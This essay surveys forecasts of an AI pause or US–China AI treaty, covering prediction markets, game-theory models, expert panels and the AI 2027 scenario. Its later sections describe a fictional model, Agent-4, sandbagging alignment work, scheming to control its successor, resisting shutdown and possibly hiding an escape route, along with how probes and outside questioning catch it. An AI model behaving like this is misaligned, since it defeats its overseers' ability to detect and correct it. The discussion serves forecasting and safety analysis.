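Suppose the same question traded at 23 cents on an exchange that uses dollars and pays no interest on stakes. A trader who is certain there will be no moratorium could buy No at 77 cents in March 2026 and collect a dollar in January 2034. In a savings account at 4% interest, her 77 cents would grow to about $1.04 over the same period, so she has no reason to trade. A buyer of Yes would need to think the chance is at least 31% to do better than the savings account. The price could therefore stay at 23 cents even if every trader put the chance between 0% and 31%.

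If p is the price of Yes and T the number of years left, a winning No share grows at a rate of −ln(1 − p)/T per year, which is also the yearly rate of the event that the price implies. When that rate is below the interest rate, holding No until the deadline earns less than a savings account, even for a trader who is sure to win. Here the rate is 3.4%. The trader could sell earlier at a profit if the price of Yes fell, but that depends on other people changing their minds.

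Manifold users bet play money, called mana, so a long-term bet costs them the chance to bet the same mana on questions that end sooner, rather than interest from a savings account. A user who can make 10% a year on those shorter bets would turn 77 mana into about 161 by 2034, so the distortion could be even larger than with real money. But many people bet mana for fun and may not care about the return.

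One reader of Kendiukhov's post objected that on many of his questions about human extinction, nobody would be alive to collect on Yes. The moratorium question has a milder version of this problem, affecting bets on No. Suppose a bettor sees a 10% chance of a moratorium and a 20% chance that there is no moratorium and humanity goes extinct. She should ignore the extinction case when betting, because she could not spend her winnings, so she would value Yes at 10/80, or 12.5%.

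### Treaty questions on Metaculus

Metaculus users don't stake anything, so interest rates shouldn't affect their forecasts. The site has asked about a US–China deal in several ways:

| Copy of the page | Event | Deadline | Forecast | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Both are party to a treaty | 2030 | 20% | 4% |
| January 2025 | Both have signed a treaty | 2030 | 35% | 8% |
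| July 2025 | Both are party to a treaty | 2030 | 19% | 5% |
| August 2025 | Both are party to a treaty | 2030 | 16% | 4% |
| June 2026 | They agree to limit frontier AI development | 2029 | 9% | 4% |

Three of the rows come from Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024), which covers any treaty that "controls or monitors AI development". A treaty that only required the two countries to report large training runs would presumably count. Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures* shows that 22 people had answered by August 2025. Their forecast was 16%, the same probability that the AI Pathways workshop gave in 2023 for a treaty on openness about training runs with the same target year.

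In July 2025 the forecasters gave a treaty a 30% chance by 2035 and a 40% chance by 2040. These forecasts imply a chance of about 3% a year after 2030, compared with 5% a year before then.

For Metaculus' *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development*, 19 people forecast whether both countries would sign such a treaty. Their probabilities were much higher, at 35% by 2030, 59% by 2035 and 71% by 2040. Signing is easier than becoming a party, because a US president can sign a treaty that the Senate never approves. If the two groups of forecasters otherwise agreed, their forecasts imply that a treaty signed by 2035 had roughly an even chance of being in force by then. But with so few forecasters, much of the gap may be due to chance.

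The last row is the only forecast from after October 2025, when the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on superintelligence. It is also the closest to a pause and, with 144 forecasters on Metaculus, the best supported. Its yearly rate is about the same as the earlier ones even though it covers a stronger measure than a monitoring treaty, so forecasters may have become slightly more optimistic about a deal. But they clearly did not expect the institute's statement to change much.

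Manifold's figures from before and after the statement are even less informative. A question on whether any developed country would limit compute for AI training "by 2026" stood at 21% in April 2025 and 17% in December. If the deadline was the end of 2025, 17% was far too high by December. Another question, *Will the US and China Release a Joint Statement*, gave a 25% chance that the two governments would commit to a shared AI safety benchmark by the end of 2027, but apparently nobody had traded on it.

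A new international body looks more likely than a limit on development. In July 2026, Metaculus put the chance of a new international organization focused on AI safety before 2029 at 35%, based on 86 forecasters. Only three G7 countries would need to take part, so neither the US nor China would have to join.

In late September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed in Washington to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for AI incidents. The agreement, which *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) discusses, has no provisions for verification or enforcement and should not resolve any of these questions as Yes. How the forecasts have moved since is unclear, but one would expect some rise, because governments rarely agree to limits without talking first.

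The rise should probably be small for questions that end in 2029. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, published in August, predicted a process of at least one to two years that was unlikely to lead to a single arms-control treaty. One obstacle it identified was that Beijing had no agency clearly in charge of evaluating frontier AI risks.

### When stopping is in a state's own interest

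A common argument against a moratorium is that a state gains by continuing while its rival stops, even if both would be better off stopping. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint, uses game theory to work out when a state would not gain by doing so. In the model, each of two states either pauses or races towards superintelligence. Racing gives a state a better chance of building it first, but a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, which is a catastrophe for both.

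A state that wins safely gets a payoff of 1, and its rival gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control, both pay a cost C. Suppose that the two states are equally capable, that the winner takes everything (W = 1), and that the uncertainty about the technology is at the lower of the two levels the paper plots (σ = 0.1). Its formulas then give three ranges:

- If C is below about 1.6, each state races whatever the other does.
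- If C is between 1.6 and 8.9, each prefers to pause if the other pauses, but to race if the other races.
- If C is above 8.9, each pauses even if the other races.

In the middle range, either a moratorium or a race can hold, depending on whether the states trust each other. A large lead creates a different problem. If one state would win 88% of the time when both make the same choice, and C is 2, the leader pauses whatever the other state does, while the other state races because it sees a chance to overtake.

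In the model, a moratorium becomes more attractive the more governments fear losing control. The model does not support a specific figure such as 23%, because nobody has measured C or W and the thresholds depend heavily on the assumed risk. If racing had a 5% chance of catastrophe instead of 15%, the lower threshold would rise from 1.6 to 2.9. Anyone who thinks that losing control means human extinction would probably put C far above 8.9, in which case both states should have stopped already. Presumably their governments do not accept the 15%, or do not think about the decision in this way.

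Roussel and colleagues cite the 2023 pause letter, polls, the international AI safety summits and Biden's executive order as evidence that the fear is growing. The order is a poor example, since Trump revoked it. A better one is from May 2026, when *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reported that alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model had led the Trump administration to explore an emergency channel with China. The administration had previously shown little interest in such talks. This shift is in the direction the model predicts, but an emergency channel is much less than an agreement to halt development.

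Six months later, Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, also argued that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each country. If they are right, the difficulty is convincing each country that the other will keep its word.

### Why negotiators expect no treaty

People who have negotiated arms control tend to be more pessimistic than game theorists about a US–China AI treaty. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, brothers who co-founded Gladstone AI and wrote an assessment of catastrophic AI risk commissioned by the US government, interviewed leading arms-control negotiators. They published the results as "Arms control negotiators think there won't be a U.S.-China AI treaty" and discussed the findings in October 2026 with Liron Shapira, host of the podcast Doom Debates. Jeremie Harris called a treaty a "non-starter" because the Senate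 would have to ratify it.

Ratifying a treaty requires the support of two-thirds of the senators voting, which is a strong reason to forecast a low probability that the US will be party to one. The requirement matters much less for the other questions, because a president can make many international agreements without the Senate and Manifold's rules accept a coordinated policy.

Past negotiations with China give a more general reason to doubt that an agreement will be reached. Seth Center led the State Department's delegation to AI talks in Geneva in 2024. In WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026), he recalls that the Americans took the task seriously while the Chinese "decided to play for geopolitical advantage". According to the Los Angeles Times, the Chinese delegates treated runaway AI as an almost theoretical concern and soon turned the conversation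 to US export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that China sees any American proposal for limits as a trap. According to The Star's *US unlikely to convince China to join new nuclear arms control agreement* (2026), China has also repeatedly refused to join a new nuclear arms agreement with the US and Russia.

But six months after the Geneva talks, the two countries agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons, so bad talks did not rule out a narrow deal. Center also thinks China has changed since then. More of its researchers take the risks seriously, its leaders speak about them more openly, and having several capable models has made it more confident. However, he says Beijing might see American worries about safety as an opportunity to sell its models worldwide while US companies slow down.

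Verification is the hardest problem. The Associated Press's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026), published a week before the summit, quotes Trump's adviser David Sacks, who claims that China has "already rejected" slowing down and that nobody could check whether it kept a promise to do so. Dodge and Hochberg argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026) that China would cheat. Satellites can count missile silos, but a data centre looks much the same from above whether it is training a model or serving customers.

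### A deal after a disaster

The Harris brothers expect a deal of some kind, but only after what they call an "AI Chernobyl". Jeremie Harris's example is an AI incident in which 93 million people lose power for a month and two million die. He expects Trump to meet Xi directly afterwards and insist that China stop. Nonzero's *The coming US-China rapprochement*, a July newsletter, used Jeremie Harris's views to argue that China hawks would come to support treaties. That argument is compatible with his forecast, since someone can want an agreement and still think it will take a catastrophe to get one.

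The Council on Foreign Relations cites a precedent in the nuclear talks between Washington and Moscow, which produced nothing substantive until the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. Within nine months of the crisis, the two countries had signed a hotline agreement and a treaty banning some nuclear tests. The Senate approved the treaty the same year it was signed, so a crisis might also weaken Harris's objection about ratification. But the treaty left out underground tests, largely because the two sides could not agree on inspections. An AI halt would raise the same difficulty, and Harris thinks the technology to verify a Chinese halt doesn't exist yet. He wants the US to prepare its means of enforcement before the disaster.

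If half of such disasters led to a moratorium that met all four conditions, the chance of one before 2034 would have to be as high as 46% for this route alone to justify the 23% on Manifold. Half seems generous, because a hurried deal between two presidents would leave out the EU and the UK, and without a way to verify the deal, the question might resolve No by default.

### How long a pause could hold

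*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) argues that even a verified pause may become harder to maintain over time. It models a leading country and a follower six months behind. Both stop improving their AI models but keep adding computing power, which doubles every six months. If one cheats, it can use all the chips it has built up, so the longer the pause has lasted, the less time the other has to notice and respond. The time the follower would need to catch up with the halted leader falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 5.74 months after two years.

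With less time to respond, each country has to monitor the other more closely, which costs more. In Gan's example, the cost exceeds the value of cooperation once the catch-up time falls below 6.89 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause. If both countries also commit to safety research and can verify it, cooperation remains worthwhile until month 25.5. Halving the cost of monitoring instead keeps cooperation worthwhile until month 31.8, while doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the first day. If David Sacks is right that nobody can verify Chinese compliance, the cost of monitoring is in effect infinite.

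A follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Easing export controls on chips is an obvious concession for American negotiators to offer China, but in this model it would make a pause harder to sustain. Limiting the growth of computing power on both sides should make one easier to sustain, since that growth shortens the response time.

Gan does not estimate how likely the two countries are to sign an agreement, and in the model a race between them is as stable an outcome as a pause. The model's limits on the length of a pause come from an illustrative scenario in which unrestrained development has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. They count only the resources spent on monitoring, not the security risk of letting a rival's inspectors into data centres, so the real limit could well be shorter. In Plan A, a scenario from the forecasting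 group AI Futures Project, the US and China pause for five years, almost twice as long as the model supports even if monitoring took half the resources. Manifold's moratorium question is easier to satisfy, because it would still resolve as Yes if a pause collapsed after 19 months.

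## Estimates from expert panels and named forecasters

The organiser of an expert panel chooses who answers, whereas nobody checks what Manifold's bettors know about treaties or AI. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better forecasts, has questioned experts and superforecasters about AI since 2022. Much of this work is about how fast AI will progress and how much harm it will do, but a few questions touch on government restrictions.

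### Blocking a release

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) collects monthly forecasts from AI scientists, industry leaders and policy researchers. Its ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, included a question on when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave this a 50% chance by 2030.

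The median expert also gave a 25% chance by 2028 and a 75% chance by 2034. These figures reflect a typical expert's uncertainty, not disagreement among the experts. If each date means the start of that year, the chance per year stays between 16% and 18%. If it means the end of the year, the chance is closer to 11% a year through 2028 and higher afterwards.

Experts on both sides cited companies that hold back their own models. Those who expected an early restriction saw Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived. They thought the first government action might come under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, whose powers were due to take effect in August 2026. Those who expected a late restriction argued that governments need not act if companies restrain themselves, and that governments usually regulate how people use a technology rather than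 whether a company may release it.

The survey closed two days before the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order did not count toward the survey's question because Anthropic had already released the models. If it had come four days earlier, before the release, it might well have settled the question. The timing fits the argument that governments act after release, but a three-day gap between release and order is little evidence of a settled preference.

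GPT-5.6 is harder to classify. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #76* describes a US government decision to restrict access to the model, this time before a general release. But the government asked OpenAI for the restriction and did not order it. The Forecasting Research Institute planned to monitor whether events around GPT-5.6 met its criteria, but it is unclear what it decided. If a request is enough to meet them, an event that the median expert thought as likely as not by 2030 happened within weeks of the survey.

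The panel apparently did not think that a restriction would have to wait for a disaster. In the same wave, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about 16% by 2031, so even if every such event led straight to a restriction, disasters would explain less than a third of the 50%. Medians from different questions don't combine exactly, but the gap is large. The AI Pathways participants had given compute restrictions by 2025 only a 10% chance without a catastrophe. The difference is understandable, since a government can hold back one product much more easily than it can limit everyone's computing power.

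### Regulation in the older studies

The institute's first large project on these risks was a tournament in 2022. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that 169 forecasters (80 superforecasters and 89 experts) took part in four months of forecasting and discussion. The AI experts thought human extinction from AI far more likely than the superforecasters did, and neither group persuaded the other.

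In April and May 2023, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues ran a follow-up study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, to find out why people disagree about AI risk. They brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, for eight weeks. By the end, the median worried participant put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, down from 25%. The median sceptic put it at 0.12%, up from 0.10%.

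One of the main sources of disagreement was how well society would respond to dangerous AI. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates during the project, and three of them said this was because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention after GPT-4. So an estimate of catastrophe, such as 20%, presumably already allows for the chance that governments will intervene, but readers can't work out from it how large the forecaster thinks that chance is.

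The institute also asked people what would change their minds. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about which events would shift their estimates of extinction risk, and turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Regulation proved awkward to turn into a question:

- One person suggested watching for a failure to build adequate regulation for powerful AI. The team never completed a question on it.
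- Another suggested "no progress on AI discourse/regulation by 2030". The resulting question measures private investment in AI and public opinion of it, and doesn't mention any law.
- A third imagined a disaster that leads the US, China and others to coordinate closely. The question became whether an international body with both countries as members would promote AI development standards and verify compliance with them by 2050. The standards would not have to limit training.

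For comparison, the study also included popular questions from forecasting sites, such as a Metaculus question on whether the US would restrict compute capacity before 2050. As in the version with an earlier deadline, the limit had to apply to total computing power, but a limit set by a city council would count.

Eight superforecasters judged how much they would learn about extinction risk from the answer. On the study's scale, 100% means that the answer would tell them for certain whether AI will cause extinction. The compute question scored 0.13%, which put it 17th of 23. It would be easy to conclude that the superforecasters thought restrictions pointless, but the score depends on two things, how likely the event is and how much it would change their minds. Suppose that two forecasters both start with a 0.25% chance of extinction, the group's average:

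- The first gives compute restrictions a 30% chance and thinks they would reduce the risk by a fifth.
- The second gives them a 2% chance and thinks they would reduce the risk by nearly four-fifths.

Both would score the question at about 0.13%. The second forecaster thinks restrictions would be extremely valuable but almost certainly won't happen.

The highest score, 6.34%, went to a question about whether AI would unintentionally kill more than a million people and experts would then judge that the world's response had not noticeably reduced the risk. That score came largely from one respondent, so it is weak evidence about superforecasters in general. Still, it suggests that a sceptic could learn more from a government's failure to act after a disaster than from a law passed before one.

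### A government with its own project

A government running an AI project itself could also stop training without restricting anyone. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* reports on a three-hour workshop in which six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy estimated the probability that a project led by the US government would build and acquire the first AI system that makes AI research ten times faster. A project counted as government-led only if the government could decide when training started and stopped and would get the finished model for its own use.

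The central estimate was 34%, with a 90% confidence interval from 11% to 61%. This does not measure the chance that the government will be able to halt frontier training, because a regulator that could stop a company's training run but had no claim on the model would not meet the definition. Neither would a government that took over the leading project and stopped it permanently, because it would never finish the model. The estimate is therefore of little use for judging the likelihood of a permanent halt, although it can include cases with a temporary one.

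### Barnett's case for an indefinite pause

Matthew Barnett's market on US legal restrictions resolved No, but he made a much bolder forecast in 2023, in the debate on pausing AI that Ben West hosted. He gave a 10% to 50% chance that society would impose legal restrictions on developing advanced AI that have no fixed, predictable end and delay its proliferation by more than ten years compared with no regulation. The estimate deserves some caution because Barnett was arguing against such a pause, and a high probability made his warning more urgent.

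The forecast has no deadline, and nobody can observe when advanced AI would have spread without regulation, so the forecast is almost impossible to score, even long afterwards. This is a serious weakness when the range runs from unlikely to even odds.

Barnett saw three ways an indefinite pause could happen. Governments could write an open-ended ban into law, as they have for human cloning. They could extend a temporary pause, as happened with nuclear power in Germany. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month moratorium, which became part of a plan to close all its reactors. Or governments could regulate so strictly that the effect is the same as a ban. Barnett's example is the United States, where building nuclear plants is legal but nuclear capacity has barely changed since 1990.

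He expected governments to extend a temporary pause by default, because he saw no way to prove that a new AI system is safe. A model might hide its intentions even from people examining it closely, and he doubted that researchers could rule this out within six months, or perhaps within decades. Waiting would also make restarting more frightening, because computing power would keep accumulating and AI might improve very suddenly once developers could use it. People who fear for their jobs might also want to keep the ban for reasons unrelated to safety.

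Historical moratoriums only partly support Barnett. Scientists soon lifted their 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research, and the 2014 pause on gain-of-function research (experiments that can make viruses more dangerous) also ended. Restrictions on above-ground nuclear tests, human cloning and editing the genes of human embryos lasted, but none of these activities offered profits close to those that companies expect from AI. Barnett argued that a country that broke a ban on AI could become richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade, which is a strong reason to expect somebody to break it.

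Barnett assumed that the price of computation halves every two to three years. At that rate, if an international ban made hardware eleven times as expensive, progress in hardware would cancel the increase in seven to ten years. He also cited an estimate that better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given result every nine months, at least in computer vision. If both trends continued, they would cancel the increase in about two years. To hold back advanced AI for a decade, governments would also have to stop most research on algorithms, and Barnett thought this would probably require a global police state.

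Probably the best reply to Barnett's probability came from a participant in the debate who argued that people and states would almost certainly give up a pause rather than live under totalitarian rule. If Barnett is right about what an indefinite pause requires, and states would refuse to accept it, such a pause is very unlikely to last. Barnett answered that a totalitarian world government was not as improbable as his critic thought, but this makes his forecast depend on an event that most people would consider much less likely than an AI law.

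Another reply was that a moratorium need not cover everything. Governments could let research continue and approve particular kinds of AI once experts judged them safe, just as a nuclear test ban can allow laboratory work. Barnett objected that a moratorium normally means not building the technology at all. The definition affects the probability, because a permit system seems easier to pass and maintain than a total ban but might not delay advanced AI by ten years.

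One of Barnett's premises, that calls for restrictions would become more frequent and more extreme as AI improved, has held up well. Since his forecast, campaigners have called for a ban on superintelligence, and Senator Bernie Sanders has backed a bill to make such a ban permanent. But binding rules have not kept up, and the only federal reporting rule for large training runs lasted less than fifteen months.

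The premise about proof has held up less well. The US government lifted its order against Fable 5 once Anthropic could block the known technique, without requiring proof that the model was safe. This is only modest evidence against him, because an order to suspend access is easier to withdraw than a ban on training. New York's one-year halt on large data centres will be another small test. In July 2027 the state will have to end it or extend it, as Germany did with its moratorium.

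The lower end of Barnett's range looks more reasonable than the upper end. Even a 10% probability depends on a restriction that could work in every country able to train a frontier model and last through several changes of government.

### Regulation of use

Scott Alexander also thinks regulation could delay AI for a long time, but he places the delay after AGI arrives. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he defines AGI as AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gives a 50% chance that AI will actually be doing at least half of those jobs within ten years of AGI's arrival, and he attributes almost all of the chance of a longer wait to regulation.

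Alexander's estimate for a decade of delay caused mostly by law is close to the top of Barnett's range. The forecasts are compatible because Barnett meant laws on developing AI, while Alexander mainly meant obstacles to using it. For example, a hospital might wait twelve years for permission to let an AI diagnose patients while developers train better models every few months. Alexander gives a 50% chance that AI will be clearly smarter than the top human experts in most fields within four years of AGI, usually before the first AGI has spread through the economy.

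Alexander has reasons to think the wait could be shorter. Regulation delayed the self-driving taxi company Waymo by only about five years, and some jobs need no government approval at all. Success in those jobs could persuade regulators elsewhere. None of this regulation would limit a training run, so his number is the wrong one for forecasting a pause.

### Dates that leave out a pause

Many forecasters estimate when AGI will arrive rather than whether its development will be paused. Their dates still depend on whether there is a pause, since a long one would delay AGI. Alexander gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. His reasons for expecting it later don't include a deliberate halt and are mostly technical, such as a shortage of computing power around 2028 or a basic flaw in current methods.

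Astral Codex Ten mostly defers to the AI Futures Project's timelines, though not to the shorter ones in the project's scenario AI 2027. In their August 2026 update, the project's forecasters assume that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible. Their dates are therefore conditional forecasts, and anyone estimating when AGI will actually arrive has to account separately for the chance of a slowdown.

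Suppose a model's probability of AGI by 2030 is 50% if nobody pauses, and there is a 20% chance of a pause long enough to prevent that. If the chance of a pause doesn't depend on how fast progress would otherwise be, the unconditional probability of AGI by 2030 is the 80% chance of no such pause times 50%, or 40%.

They are probably not independent. Governments and companies are more likely to stop AI when it is improving quickly and frightening people, and those are the cases in which AGI would otherwise have arrived by 2030. A link in the opposite direction is also possible, because AI could improve so fast that nobody has time to organise a pause. In all three cases below, the overall chance of a pause is 20%:

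| Assumption | Chance of a pause if AGI would otherwise arrive by 2030 | Chance of a pause if it would not | AGI by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| Fast progress causes alarm | 35% | 5% | 32.5% |
| Fast progress leaves no time | 10% | 30% | 45% |

The second row seems the most realistic. OpenAI's pause in August 2026 and the US order against Fable 5 were both reactions to the models' new capabilities. Slower progress would have made both less likely.

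A short pause matters far less. If AGI has a 50% chance of arriving in the next four years, at a constant rate, a one-year pause lowers that chance to about 41%. If the pause itself has only a 20% chance of happening, the overall chance of AGI is 48%, a difference too small to notice in forecasts this uncertain. A six-week pause, the length of Anthropic's delay, would have almost no effect.

The Forecasting Research Institute also uses conditional forecasts. In LEAP's ninth wave, the median expert gave a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 if progress to 2030 is rapid, and 1% if it is slow. The difference doesn't measure the effect of a pause, because progress might be slow for the reason that AI is hard to improve, which would make it less dangerous for decades. After a pause, the chips and methods would still exist, and developers could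 resume quickly. Some panellists also expected smaller disasters to lead to protective laws before one that large, so even the 5% allows for some government action.

Combining the 5% and the 1% requires the probability of rapid progress, and LEAP's figure for this has caused confusion. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that the survey asked what percentage of LEAP panellists in 2030 would choose "rapid" to describe what had happened, not how likely rapid progress was. The LEAP team corrected its wording but maintained that the major findings were unaffected.

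The two questions can have very different answers. An expert might see a 30% chance of rapid progress, and expect 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 5% if it doesn't. Her average forecast for the share is then 30.5%, but her median forecast is 5%, because she thinks slower progress is more likely. If a reader took that 5% as her probability of rapid progress and ignored any scenario in between, the combined risk of catastrophe by 2050 would be 1.2%, rather than the 2.2% implied by her actual probability of 30%.

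## The slowdown branch of AI 2027 and other written scenarios

Scenario writers have to decide who would restrict AI and why, which a forecast such as "50% by 2030" leaves out. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), probably the best-known scenario, follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, as its AI begins to improve itself. In one ending, OpenBrain races on and its AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. In the other, a committee slows the company down for a few months and humans stay in control.

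### How the authors wrote it

The authors started from the present and wrote one period at a time, asking at each point what would happen next. They scrapped their drafts and started over many times. Their material included expert interviews, extrapolated trends and tabletop exercises.

In the podcast interview *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, says the forecast of computing power was made early and used directly in the plot. The forecasts of when AI would automate coding, and how fast it would improve after that, came later. Moving the plot by a year would have meant a lot of rewriting, so the authors changed little and used those forecasts mainly to explain their reasoning.

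AI 2027 is much less certain about 2027 than about 2025 and 2026. It says the AI progress it describes for 2027 could plausibly take up to five times as long, or as little as a fifth of the time. By October 2027, when the plot divides, the scenario relies on guesses about the strategy of AI systems more capable than the best humans in most fields. It compares guessing their strategy to predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player.

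AI 2027 reached its racing ending by working forward period by period. It added the slowdown ending afterwards, starting from the same fork and choosing what would most likely leave humans in control. The slowdown ending is therefore a guess at how things might go well and a poor guide to what usually follows a decision to slow down, since humans could still lose control after the same committee vote.

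### The evidence against Agent-4

In September 2027 OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of Agent-4, a model that is better at AI research than any human. The company wants it to design a successor that follows OpenBrain's written rules. Agent-4 instead plans to make the successor serve Agent-4. Two findings partly give it away:

- When an older model, Agent-3, adds random noise to copies of Agent-4, they get better at some alignment tasks, as if they had been putting effort into doing them badly.
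- Probes of the model's internal activity suggest that copies are thinking about deception and AI takeover, sometimes during work that has nothing to do with either.

Neither finding is proof, because the probes often give false alarms. AI 2027 also says it is very plausible that nobody would catch such scheming, so OpenBrain's safety team is lucky to have any evidence before the vote.

OpenBrain's alignment researchers describe the evidence in an internal memo. The safety team wants to stop using Agent-4 and have Agent-3 help build a more transparent system. The company's leaders are interested, but the leading Chinese company, DeepCent, is only two months behind. In October a whistleblower leaks the memo to The New York Times. Congress issues subpoenas, European leaders hold summits demanding a pause, and 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. The White House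 was already nervous before the leak, partly because OpenBrain was becoming so powerful.

### A vote by company and government

The White House expands its existing defence contract with OpenBrain to set up an Oversight Committee, but does not order a halt. Several government employees sit on the committee alongside the company's leaders. Worried researchers ask the committee to end all internal use of Agent-4. Their opponents call the evidence inconclusive and warn that a slowdown would give up America's lead. The chief executive suggests more safety training and closer monitoring while work continues at almost full speed.

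The committee votes 6–4 to continue using Agent-4 in the racing ending and 6–4 to slow down and reassess in the slowdown ending. Two members changing sides would turn one ending into the other. AI 2027 doesn't specify how the company's or the government's members voted.

AI 2027 gives no probability for either outcome, so its two close votes should not be read as even odds. Lifland and his co-authors based the racing ending on what seemed most plausible to them. When the host of AXRP said he understood them to consider the race more likely, Lifland did not dispute it. One can infer only that they put the slowdown below 50%.

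In AI 2027, OpenBrain and the government decide on the slowdown together, which places it between a company pause and a government-imposed restriction. No law or order compels OpenBrain to slow down, but officials have votes in the decision, and the company knows that the White House has considered replacing its chief executive. The White House dropped that idea only after employees protested.

The slowdown is also much milder than most of the pauses forecasters have been asked about. OpenBrain first cuts the link that lets copies of Agent-4 share memories, so they have to write to each other in English. It then brings in several dozen outside researchers, who question isolated copies, catch them in contradictory lies and get Agent-4 shut down. By November the company has trained a more transparent replacement, Safer-1. With Safer-1, OpenBrain still makes progress on algorithms 20 times as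 fast as people would alone, compared with the 70 times possible with Agent-4. Superintelligence arrives in April 2028, about four months later than in the racing ending.

A question about whether a developer would stop all large training runs should resolve No in the slowdown branch of AI 2027, because OpenBrain spends the month of the vote training a new model.

### What the government does about rivals and China

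The government intervenes most forcefully in November 2027, to protect OpenBrain's lead. The President uses the Defense Production Act, the law behind Biden's reporting rule, to shut down the advanced AI projects of the five companies closest behind OpenBrain. He has most of their computing power sold to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's AI computing rises from 20% to 50%. The rival chief executives agree in exchange for a place in the merged project. AI 2027 acknowledges that the plan would be a political and legal nightmare if the executives fought it.

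This merger is closer to a government-imposed restriction than the vote is, because it ends frontier development at five companies. A question on whether the US would legally stop a training run could resolve Yes because of the merger, even though its purpose is to build more powerful AI sooner than China.

By December, OpenBrain has lost its lead over DeepCent because of the slowdown, although OpenBrain has five times as much computing power. China wants both sides to slow down and considers going to war if the US refuses. Diplomats discuss a full pause, a joint research project and an international inspectorate, but choose none of them because neither country is convinced that technical checks would expose cheating. According to AI 2027, the easiest halt to verify would be one in which inspectors confirm that the chips are switched off, but both countries would have to give up a great deal.

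The US and Chinese governments don't agree to a pause in either ending of AI 2027. In the slowdown ending, they sign a treaty in July 2028, negotiated largely by their AI systems, and start replacing their chips with ones that can run only AI that complies with it, but superintelligence already exists by then. The treaty would probably not resolve Manifold's moratorium question to yes, because the question requires a limit meant to halt frontier training or prevent AGI. In the racing ending, China offers major concessions for a pause and most Americans favour talks, but the President refuses because the US is winning.

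### Objections and replies

Readers have asked why Agent-4 lets the company cut its shared memory without resisting. One AI 2027 author called this a good objection, but replied that Agent-4 might be brilliant at AI research and much worse at office politics, that the committee could decide out of its sight, and that trying to escape would have been very risky. He also conceded that an Agent-4 able to talk its way out of trouble would lead to the racing ending, so the objection may count against the slowdown ending. One reader answered that doing nothing was risky too, and that Agent-4 could have hidden a way to escape in the company's network beforehand. The reader's argument seems stronger, since the same story puts Agent-4 in charge of OpenBrain's cybersecurity.

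*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), the AI Futures Project's follow-up to its own *AI 2027* scenario, drops this assumption. Agent-4 resists the attempt to shut it down, and OpenBrain has two strong American competitors only one month behind, because the real race looked closer in early 2026 than *AI 2027* had assumed. The smaller lead matters a lot for forecasting a pause, because one committee can slow the frontier if one company is far ahead, but competitors only a month behind would overtake that company before it had finished its tests.

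A further weakness of the slowdown branch is that it requires the alignment problem to be solved within a few months. Lifland said on AXRP that the authors spent a while trying to write a slowdown that ended well even if alignment took much longer, but could not make one seem realistic because the geopolitics it needed were very hard to justify. Their difficulty is some evidence that long pauses are unlikely, though it may partly reflect starting the story with China two months behind.

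AI 2027 states in two appendices that its slowdown ending is not a recommendation. It considers slowing down the better choice at the fork but doesn't endorse many of the later decisions, and it calls the technical assumptions optimistic. The AI 2027 team published its actual proposal in July 2026. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the proposal would delay superintelligence until 2040, partly by slowing research, and would spread power across more companies and countries, whereas the merger in the slowdown ending concentrates it.

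### How events compare so far

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, in which the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions in early 2026, concludes that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure the authors later raised. The 65% comes from averaging by category, which the authors preferred because seven of the 15 individual predictions concerned computing power. The median of the individual predictions was higher, at 84%.

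| Measure | Scenario | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Date of a $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading US company's advantage over the next | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

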